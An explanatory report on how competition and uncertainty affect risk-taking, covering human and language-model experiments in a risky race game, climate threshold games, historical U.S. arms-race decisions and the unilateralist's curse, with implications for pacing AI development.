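At the two higher levels of risk, players did much better if both were careful. Two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%.

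Before collecting data, Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. Both predictions failed. After the first round, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their attitudes to risk did not predict how often they chose it.

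Domingos and Han added the 10% version later, and players in it chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other versions is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but the level of risk may not have caused it. The three versions ran at different times and drew different people. South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% version, 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. The difference was no longer significant in an analysis that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitudes to risk.

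### Following a rival

After the two predictions failed, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Their best-known findings come from this exploratory search, so the findings are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. Domingos and Han used logistic regression, in which a one-unit increase in a variable with coefficient b multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by eᵇ.

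The clearest pattern was that players followed their rivals' choices. In the fullest analysis, among players who had just chosen Safe and were in an average position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to do so later (coefficient 0.217), though this result fell just short of significance.

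The evidence about how falling behind affects risk-taking is less clear than the paper's title suggests. A player one step behind had odds of choosing Unsafe about a third higher than a player who was level, but only when both players had just chosen Safe (the coefficient for each step of lead was −0.296, p = 0.048). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those who were ahead took slightly more risk (the combined coefficient was −0.296 + 0.466 = 0.170). Position had no clear effect in a simpler analysis that averaged over these situations.

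Even the finding about rivals does not show cause and effect. Domingos and Han point out that each player's moves depend on everything both players have done so far. When they used a model that gave each pair its own baseline, the coefficient for the rival's last move fell to 0.282 and narrowly lost statistical significance (p = 0.057). A stronger test would pair people with a rival whose moves the researchers controlled.

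Recklessness in this race also endangered only the winner's own earnings. The loser kept whatever they had earned along the way, so a cautious player could avoid all risk by staying slightly behind and giving up the prize. But coming second would not protect anyone from a catastrophe that harmed everyone. The experiment shows how people gamble with their own money under competition, but not how willing they are to endanger others.

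### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. People chose it 56% of the time, and the three Gemini models 73% to 83%.

The models also differed in how they responded to risk. The table shows how often people and five of the models chose Unsafe at each maximum risk.

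| Maximum risk | People | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

Claude Opus 5's choices changed the most with the level of risk. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high.

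A model with a similar average to people can still play very differently. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but a rival's last move, which was the best predictor of what people would do next, helped little in predicting what the model would do. Pham and colleagues also sorted the first five rounds into eleven common patterns of play. People produced all eleven, while all of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two.

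In a separate test, Pham and colleagues varied the models' instructions, describing the company's executive as anything from very cautious to very fond of risk. The share of Unsafe choices was between 50 and 98 percentage points higher with the most risk-loving description than with the most cautious one, depending on the model. A company that used such a model to plan its strategy could therefore get very different advice by changing one sentence in the instructions.

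It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test only to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. The seven may have done better, but we can't tell from their choices alone whether they were reasoning about the race.

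Adding players had no consistent effect on how often the models chose Unsafe. Pham and colleagues ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84%, 87% and 84%. Each figure comes from 30 races, and adding a player also changed the payoffs in every round. These results therefore do little to settle theorists' disagreement about whether more rivals make a race more dangerous.

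### When everyone shares the disaster

Economists and biologists have studied shared disasters mainly with climate change in mind. In a game that Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008, each of six players starts with €40 and can put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches €120, everyone keeps the money they have left. Otherwise, they lose it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version.

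Most groups missed the target. Even at 90% risk, only about half reached it, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that used the same game. Reaching the target leaves players better off only when the risk is above 50%, a break-even point that *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) also gives. If everyone pays a fair share of €20, each player keeps €20 for certain. If nobody pays anything, each player can expect to keep €36 at 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. The groups that failed at 90% risk therefore did badly by their own standards, even though everyone knew the odds.

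The players in that game could not discuss what to do. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let players communicate and varied what they knew about the danger. The 400 players were German students, in groups of ten. Each could contribute up to 20 poker chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each player in the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer chips than a threshold, every player lost €15. Before contributing, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

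Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that it was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, or that the loss would be between €10 and €20. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) added three narrower ranges for the threshold. The table gives the results of both papers, with ten groups in each condition. A group counts as having avoided disaster only if it contributed enough to be certain of safety.

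| Threshold (chips) | Loss | Groups that avoided disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 150 | €10–20 | 10 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €15 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 0 of 10 | 25% |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, but even modest uncertainty about the threshold made disaster much more likely. The six groups that fell short in the 145–155 condition still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. With the wider ranges, disaster was certain or nearly certain for almost every group.

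When players knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, rather than its exact value, the average proposal rose from 152 chips to 166, but the average contribution fell from 151 to 77. Many players said afterwards that they had used their proposals and pledges to get others to contribute. Even when the threshold was known, one player could make a group miss it. In both groups that missed it, a single player gave far less than they had pledged.

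### Why uncertainty about the threshold matters more

If the threshold is exactly 150 and the other nine players give 15 chips each, the tenth player decides whether the disaster happens. Giving nothing would save that player €5.25, after allowing for the €0.05 that each chip earns, but it would cost €15, so contributing is the better choice. This is still true if the loss is anywhere between €10 and €20, because even €10 is more than the saving.

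When the threshold is uncertain, a single chip is unlikely to decide whether the group avoids disaster. Suppose the threshold is between 100 and 200 chips, and the group is about to contribute all 200. Holding back one chip raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. Contributing it saves each player €0.15 on average and earns each of them another €0.05. The chip is worth €2 to the ten players together but only €0.20 to the player who pays €1 for it. Each player therefore has a reason to hold back, but if they all do so, disaster is certain.

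If X is the loss, R is the width of the range, c is the cost of a chip and b is what it earns each player, a player will buy the last chip when

X/R + b ≥ c, or R ≤ X/(c − b)

With these payoffs, the widest range that allows full cooperation is 15/0.95, or 15.8 chips. The range of 145–155 is 10 chips wide, and the range of 140–160 is 20. Theory therefore predicted that cooperation would break down between these two ranges, and in the experiment it did. This is much stronger evidence than a pattern that researchers notice only after seeing the data.

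The same problem could affect an agreement to pace AI development. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can stop at the safety threshold because they know where it is. If nobody knows which level of capability is too dangerous, each developer can tell itself that one more small advance will probably be safe. Experts may never be able to narrow the range of possible thresholds enough to prevent this. Barrett told Climate Central that uncertainty about climate thresholds can never be reduced to near zero. There is little reason to expect that thresholds for AI will be easier to locate.

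However, the formula also implies that players can tolerate a wider range when they have more to lose. With a range of 100–200, full cooperation would be an equilibrium if each player stood to lose at least €95. The loss in these experiments was only two and a half times the €6 cost of a fair share, whereas a developer would lose far more from extinction than from a delay. So uncertainty about the threshold need not rule out restraint when the danger is extreme, provided that decision-makers recognise how much they stand to lose.

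People may also cooperate more than theory predicts. In Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, 240 people played a ten-round game in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and would lose 90% of what they had left if the group's contributions fell short of a target. Groups that knew the target was $120 gave $119 on average. Groups that knew only that it was between $0 and $240 gave an average of $101, close to the $107 that would have been best for the group and far above the $11 that theory predicts for self-interested players. They still had only about a 42% chance of reaching the target, because it could be as high as $240.

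Halfway through, some groups received a warning that narrowed the range. When the new range was $84–156, they did not give significantly more in the second half than groups that received no warning. When it was $108–132, they did give significantly more, and their total contributions averaged $124. This made disaster less likely but did not reliably prevent it, since only $132 guaranteed safety. Late information can therefore help if it is precise.

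### Can students stand in for governments?

The threshold games isolate one cause by changing only what players know. They show that people can agree on a goal, understand the danger and still fail to act. So governments that announce ambitious targets and then miss them may be responding to the same incentives as the students, rather than misjudging the risk or not caring.

We cannot use these experimental games to estimate how often governments or companies would take a dangerous risk. Players in Domingos and Han's study could earn at most £5 in bonuses. A minister who fears losing a war may be more careful than someone playing for £5, or may be much less willing to let a rival get ahead. Evidence that officials and the public make similar judgment errors gives some reason to take the results seriously, but it does not show that the two groups would behave alike in a race.

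Governments can also sign treaties, inspect each other and punish cheating, while players in the threshold games were anonymous and had no way to enforce a pledge. In other ways the players had an easier task, because they all faced the same payoffs and knew the exact range of possible thresholds. Rival governments gain different amounts from winning and often disagree about whether there is any danger.

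None of these experiments combined a prize for the winner with a disaster for everyone. In the race for a prize, only a reckless winner could suffer a disaster, while in the threshold games everyone shared the disaster but nobody gained a lead by holding back chips. AI developers face both competition and the risk of a shared disaster, which would also harm people outside the race, including later generations. An experiment could add a shared disaster to the race and vary whether players know how much unsafe development would trigger it. This would test whether the fear of losing to a rival overrides the caution that a known threshold produces.

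## Were past arms-race decisions mistakes when they were made?

Governments have made such choices when much more was at stake. We know how some of them turned out, but to call one a mistake, we need to show that the people responsible ignored something they knew or could easily have found out. Declassified papers and later testimony let us check this for four American decisions: to test the first atomic bomb despite a fear that it would ignite the atmosphere, to develop the hydrogen bomb, to build missiles in response to a Soviet lead that did not exist, and to give up biological weapons.

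### The fear of burning the atmosphere

In 1942 about eight physicists met at Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb would work. One of them, Edward Teller, pointed out that the bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, so the burning air could heat the air around it until the fire had spread across the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan and warn his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe worked through the physics and found such a fire "just incredibly unlikely", as he told the journalist John Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

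Air can burn in this way only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. Most of the loss comes from hot electrons, which give off X-rays that escape through the surrounding air. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a classified report in 1946, which Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. The physicists compared the two rates:

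Safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production

If the factor is above 1, the fire goes out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed that the nuclei fuse about as often as their size allows. Even with that assumption, the factor never fell below about 1.6, and it got that low only at temperatures above 100 billion degrees. A bomb heats the air to a few million degrees. In the 1950s, experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the physicists had assumed.

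The 1946 report came a year after the first test, but according to Bethe the question was settled before the test. It is less clear how much risk the scientists would have tolerated. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million. Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability, because ignition was impossible. Nautilus adds that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of her interview with Compton took place. Teller, however, remembered an "assurance of one in a million" in a recording for Web of Stories, and said that later work had made the odds far smaller.

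If the threshold was real, whether it was too high depends on whether we count future people. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths. The Second World War killed roughly 30,000 people a day on average, so for people then alive, the gamble was worth taking if it shortened the war by even a day. But if a trillion people might live in the future, the same risk would mean three million lives lost in expectation.

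A more serious problem is that the calculation could have been wrong. Enrico Fermi thought the atmosphere was unlikely to ignite but worried about undiscovered phenomena, according to a passage from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* quoted in CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025). Weapon designers did later overlook an important reaction. They expected a hydrogen bomb tested in March 1954 to yield four to six megatons, but it yielded about fourteen, as the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* recounts. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. An error like that makes it hard to trust any calculation to one part in a million, but the calculation about the atmosphere had such a wide margin that the physicists would have had to be wrong about temperature by a factor of more than 10,000.

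So the decision to go ahead was sound on this point, but very few people took part in it. Bethe said that even Compton never saw his calculations. Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear planner who became a critic of nuclear weapons, found no evidence that the scientists had told civilian leaders about the danger. Hitler heard of it from his armaments minister, though Germany gave up on a bomb for other reasons. Physicists outside the project would have had difficulty checking the risk in wartime, but the whole world was exposed to it and only people building the bomb had judged it. If several countries had been in the same position, the group of physicists most confident that it was safe to go ahead would have decided for everyone.

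### The hydrogen bomb

In a hydrogen bomb, an atomic bomb sets off fusion in a fuel such as deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Adding fuel makes the explosion larger, with no obvious limit. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that the weapon attracted little interest before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. In August 1949 even Teller, its keenest supporter, put it last on a list of subjects for a meeting. In September an American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the Soviet test, which came about three years earlier than Los Alamos had assumed. Within weeks Teller, the physicist Ernest Lawrence and several politicians were calling for an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb.

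The General Advisory Committee (1949), scientists and engineers under Oppenheimer who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, met at the end of October. It heard from the State Department, the commission's intelligence staff and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. All eight members present opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, although they thought the bomb had a better than even chance of working within five years. Six wanted the United States to renounce it whatever other countries did. They argued that atomic bombs were enough to answer a Soviet attack, and that the hydrogen bomb could become a weapon of genocide.

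The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed that all countries promise not to develop the hydrogen bomb. This would need no inspectors, because nobody could perfect one without testing it, and other countries could probably detect a test from far away. If the Soviet Union broke the promise, the United States could go ahead.

The commission split three to two against the bomb. The Joint Chiefs supported it, and said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to. Lewis Strauss, a commissioner, argued for it by asking his colleague Henry Smyth whether the Soviets could build it, whether they might try, and whether America could then risk being without it. Smyth answered yes to the first two questions and said he didn't know the answer to the third. President Truman is said to have asked only the first question when he met his advisers on 31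 January 1950. They said that the Soviets could build it, and he announced the programme that day.

Truman and his advisers had limited information when they decided whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. Nobody had a workable design until Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found one in 1951. A Pentagon official admitted in November 1949 that military analysts had not thought deeply about what the weapon would add to an arsenal of atomic bombs. John Manley of Los Alamos wrote that Americans knew almost nothing about Soviet work, which he took as a reason to hurry.

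McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, argued in *The Missed Chance to Stop the H-Bomb* (1982) that American leaders never properly explored a ban on testing. They had a second opportunity in 1952, before the first full-scale test, when a panel under Oppenheimer, with Bundy as its secretary, advised the government to postpone the test and approach the Soviet Union. The United States went ahead with the test on 1 November, three days before a presidential election.

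The evidence from the Soviet side counts against Bundy. A group that included the physicist Andrei Sakharov had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1948 when Oppenheimer said, in October 1949, that the Soviets would not build one if the Americans did not. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion, and in November 1955 it tested one comparable to the American design.

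This is strong evidence against the majority's hope that America could lead by example. It is weaker evidence against what Fermi and Rabi proposed, because their plan allowed for a Soviet refusal. The United States could have continued its research while waiting for an answer. It also had other powerful weapons. In November 1952 it tested a 500-kiloton atomic bomb, more powerful than the Soviet device of 1953. The physicist Herbert York concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically correct.

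American testing may even have helped the Soviet programme. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argues that Soviet scientists could have learned the essential idea, strong compression of the fuel, from the fallout of the 1952 test. British scientists did learn it by analysing debris from the Soviet test of 1955. Soviet physicists later denied learning it this way and said they had failed to collect useful samples in 1952.

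Starting research was therefore a reasonable response to a rival that was in fact trying to build the bomb. Failing to ask for a ban is harder to defend. Suppose, for illustration, that a lasting ban would have been ten times as good as a few months' delay would have been bad. The offer would then have been worth making if it had more than a 10% chance of success. With Stalin in power, the chance might have been almost zero, but Truman's advisers could not have known this without asking. They saw a collective action problem, and most of them treated a race as already inevitable.

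### The missile gap

American fears about the hydrogen bomb were largely accurate, but in the late 1950s many officials feared a Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) that did not exist. The *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), which the CIA kept secret at the time, show how much American estimates differed from one another. The table compares those estimates with later figures for Soviet ICBMs ready to launch in 1961.

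| Source of the figure | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Ellsberg's figure | 4 |

For 1963, the Air Force had expected 700 Soviet missiles, the CIA 400, and the Army and Navy 200. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (September 1961) gives a range of 10–25 launchers in its published conclusions and attributes the sharp reduction from earlier estimates to new information. Ellsberg, however, wrote in his memoir that this estimate had found exactly four missiles. The United States had about 40 missiles, more than either figure.

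Intelligence analysts knew how weak their evidence on Soviet missiles was. In June 1961 the CIA (1961) explained that its bomber figures rested mainly on good information about production and military units, while its missile figures relied much more on indirect evidence and on ideas about how Soviet planners thought. According to a memorandum published by the Office of the Historian, analysts overestimated the number of missiles partly because they assumed the Soviets were steadily deploying their first type of ICBM. But the Soviets had built very few of these clumsy missiles and were waiting for a better one.

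The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by boasting about his missiles. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* notes that Soviet propaganda had carefully built up an image of great strength. The boasting was probably an error of judgment too, since it gave Americans a reason to build more missiles.

The United States had photographed parts of the Soviet Union from U-2 aircraft until the Soviets shot one down in May 1960, and its first successful spy satellite flew that August. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap and resisted demands for a much larger missile programme. Given what he knew, waiting for the photographs was a sound decision, because better information was coming. John Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and won the presidency.

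The build-up continued after the information arrived. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap. In March Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and double the production capacity for land-based Minuteman missiles. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen, and 656 missiles on submarines. The head of its bomber command had wanted 10,000 Minutemen, according to the military writer John Gresham. By several accounts, McNamara thought fewer than 1,000 would have been enough, but that Congress would not accept a smaller force.

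McNamara defended the decision in a 1967 speech. He said that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known what the Soviets were going to build, but that in 1961 it had to prepare for what they could build. That is a good answer to anyone who judges the decision by the number of missiles the Soviets had in 1961, because they could have built many more within a few years. But it does not fully explain why the United States ordered so many missiles before it saw whether the Soviets would build more. The error of judgment was the belief in a missile gap, and once analysts had corrected it, the pressure to build came from the armed forces, Congress and Kennedy's own promises. Better estimates of Soviet strength could do little to reduce that pressure.

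### Giving up biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research. His government had spent six months reviewing the programme, which dated from the Second World War. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the ability to make the weapons, but the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted to give it up. Germs act slowly and can spread in unexpected directions, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, also argued that research on these cheap weapons could show poorer countries how to threaten the United States.

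These arguments hold whether or not a rival also stops. The United States expected to be safer without the weapons either way, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma and could renounce them alone. Oppenheimer and five of his colleagues had wanted it to renounce the hydrogen bomb in the same way.

The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons, but it included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its programme. From about 1973 it ran much of the work through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to do civilian research. Soviet scientists prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists, including Meselson,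 found that plausible. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

Soviet leaders may have misjudged the United States. Ken Alibek, who was deputy head of Biopreparat before he moved to the United States, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying about having ended their biological weapons programme. If so, a false belief helped keep the Soviet programme going, and American openness might have corrected that belief. But Soviet officials may also have found the belief convenient.

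The secret Soviet programme does not show that Nixon's choice was a mistake. It gave the Soviet Union little useful advantage, because a weapon that nobody knows about cannot deter an attack. Keeping American biological weapons would not have prevented the programme either, since it had begun decades earlier and grew after the Americans stopped. Joining the treaty was a weaker decision than renouncing the weapons. American officials knew that they could not check whether others complied, and accepted this because they thought the weapons had little military value. They considered the security of the United States but not the danger to everyone else, even though an escaped strain of smallpox could have spread across the world.

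The Soviet Union hid a germ weapons programme with thousands of biologists for almost two decades, but it could not have hidden a hydrogen bomb test, which had to be done in the open air. The promise that Fermi and Rabi proposed might therefore have been strong enough for the hydrogen bomb, even though a similar promise was too weak for germ weapons.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, by Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), uses the missile gap as a warning. Its other main example is the race to build an atomic bomb before Nazi Germany. Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942 because his advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The Americans therefore had almost no competition. But Belfield and Ruhl say that the scientists were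 surely right to push for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. If there was an error, it came later, since by the end of 1944 an American intelligence mission had found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned that the Germans had given up, and he seems to have been the only scientist to leave for that reason.

American officials also underestimated threats, and two false alarms do not show that governments usually exaggerate them. Los Alamos expected the first Soviet atomic bomb three years later than it came. In the 1960s, after the missile gap had embarrassed them, analysts tended to underestimate future Soviet forces. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* explains that they failed to see how much the Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match the American missiles. Western governments also missed the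 scale of the Soviet germ programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Belfield and Ruhl do not claim that every sprint is a mistake.

In these examples, Americans overestimated the missiles that Khrushchev boasted about and underestimated the atomic bomb and the germ weapons that the Soviets hid. A handful of famous episodes can't establish a general pattern, but if there is one, officials should be most sceptical when a rival advertises its strength. Historians write more about races that ended in huge arsenals than about weapons that governments considered and dropped. For example, Oppenheimer's committee supported preparations for radiological warfare, which means contaminating an area with radioactive material, in the same report that opposed the hydrogen bomb. The United States abandoned the idea within a few years, and it rarely appears in lists of arms races. A fair sample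 would include every serious proposal for a new weapon, whether or not anyone built it.

Some people would defend even the larger build-ups, because racing may have prevented a war. The Joint Chiefs wanted the hydrogen bomb partly as a deterrent, and the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly on a large scale. Britain's rearmament in the 1930s also supports this view. It started late, but the fighters and radar it produced helped the country survive in 1940, and an earlier start might have made Hitler more cautious. A government that always discounted warnings about its rivals would have been in serious trouble in the 1930s.

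The long peace is weaker evidence for deterrence than it seems. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the two sides would still have had a 67% chance of avoiding one for 40 years. At 2% a year, the chance would have been 45%. So the peace is consistent with both successful deterrence and a dangerous gamble that happened to succeed. The American lead in missiles can also support either side of the argument. In October 1961, as the lead became clear, Khrushchev withdrew his deadline for Western forces to leave Berlin. The next year he put missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for being behind, and brought the world close to nuclear war.

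It is also uncertain how far one side's weapons led the other to build its own. An article in War on the Rocks criticises the idea of an arms race, and cites Cold War studies by people who feared that a simple picture of action and reaction had led to bad American policy. The hydrogen bomb and germ weapons support this criticism, since Soviet scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb before Truman's announcement and expanded their work on germ weapons after Nixon's. The Soviet missile build-up of the 1960s fits the simple picture better, because it was partly an attempt to catch up.

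The strongest criticism of these governments is that they seldom reviewed a decision after the reason for it had gone. In 1942 and 1950 the Americans had good reason to fear a rival's bomb. By late 1944 they knew that Germany had none, and by September 1961 they knew that the Soviets had few missiles, yet both programmes continued at full speed. This criticism does not rely on hindsight, because officials learned the new facts while they could still act on them. The exception is Nixon's 1969 review, which concluded that a weapon that had seemed necessary in the 1940s no longer served any purpose.

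## What if those who act, or those who would stop them, are overconfident?

The physicists who judged that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere were right. If several countries had each made that judgment separately, a mistake would have been more likely, an effect called the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a mathematical model of it.

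### One optimist is enough

Let V be the act's true value to everyone. Each of N parties estimates V with a random error, and acts if its estimate is above zero. When V is negative, a party wrongly acts if its error is larger than −V. If F(x) is the chance that an error is at most x, each party holds back with probability F(−V). If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one party acts is

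P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose the errors follow a normal curve and V is one standard deviation below zero. Then F(1) is 0.84, so the probability that the act happens is 16% with one party, 58% with five and 82% with ten.

Nobody in this model is selfish, and the parties' errors average out to zero, but only those who overestimate the act's value carry it out. In the example, the act is worth −1, but the parties that carry it out believe on average that it is worth about 0.5. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction, in which the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the prize's value.

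The curse is weaker when parties rely on the same evidence, because they then tend to be right or wrong together. If half the variance of each party's error came from a shared source, the chance for ten parties would fall from 82% to about 54%.

Parties can also learn from others' inaction. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, considers researchers each deciding whether to publish a risky paper. A researcher's choice matters only if all the others stay silent, which suggests that the others think the paper is harmful. But if everyone held back for this reason, nobody would ever publish, and silence would no longer be evidence of harm. In equilibrium, researchers who favour publication therefore publish only some of the time.

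Suppose any of 15 researchers can publish a paper that is as likely to be good as harmful, and each researcher judges correctly 75% of the time. If the paper is harmful and they all follow their own judgment, at least one will publish it 99% of the time. By the post's formulas, rational researchers would cut this to 43%, but would also fail to publish a good paper 18% of the time. A majority vote would make each mistake 2% of the time.

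### Sharing, caution and deference

The most direct remedy is for the parties to share their evidence and estimates before anyone acts. But they may still disagree, and they may not know who else is considering the act. Sharing can also be dangerous, for example if the evidence is a weapon design.

Parties that cannot communicate can each require a higher estimate of an act's value before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, when good and bad acts are equally common and the estimates are fairly noisy, the best threshold is 0.54 standard deviations above zero for two parties and 1 for four.

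The parties could also agree to defer to a law, a vote or a single decision-maker, while keeping their own opinions. The table applies the original model to five parties and several rules. The harmful act is worth −1 and the good one is worth 1.

| Rule | Harmful act happens | Good act is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any party can act | 58% | 0.01% |
| One chosen party decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
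| Act on the average estimate | 1% | 1% |
| All must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

Giving everyone a veto reverses the curse, because the most pessimistic party then decides. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) similarly shows that a firm with the same members can have very different attitudes to risk, depending on the rule for combining their preferences.

Giving the decision to one accountable body stops the danger from growing with the number of parties. But the body needs to hear the others' estimates, or it will be no more accurate than any one of them. American microbiologists came close to this arrangement in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975. A national body cannot solve the problem alone if other countries can carry out the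 same act, since the country that views it most favourably may still allow it.

### When is deference a mistake?

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most of those with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if everyone in such a position had deferred to the others. They suggest that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that a fair vote on the leak might have included outsiders.

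*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, argues that people already face too much pressure to conform. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. These examples do little to justify risky acts with permanent effects. Semmelweis could try handwashing in one clinic and stop if it failed, and Petrov helped by not setting off a response. A commenter pointed out that many of those who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had been involved in what the papers revealed, so they were hardly neutral judges of the common good.

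A majority can also be less informative than it looks. In another comment's example, 90% of people take their opinion from the same guru. Their agreement is then worth little more than one opinion, and a minority who reached their shared view independently might know better.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model but argues that institutions often handle the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. Leaded petrol had no such safeguard, since governments in the 1920s were not equipped to control pollution. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, where a party that acts alone cannot count on anyone else to catch its mistake. Armstrong places future AI in all three categories.

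### Who enters a race?

Races can select for optimism too. Suppose twenty companies could build a technology that is really worth −1 to each of them, on the same scale as before. About three would overestimate it enough to start, and the most optimistic would probably move fastest. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, shows that even people who reason correctly tend to overestimate the chances of the action they choose, because they choose the one they think most likely to succeed.

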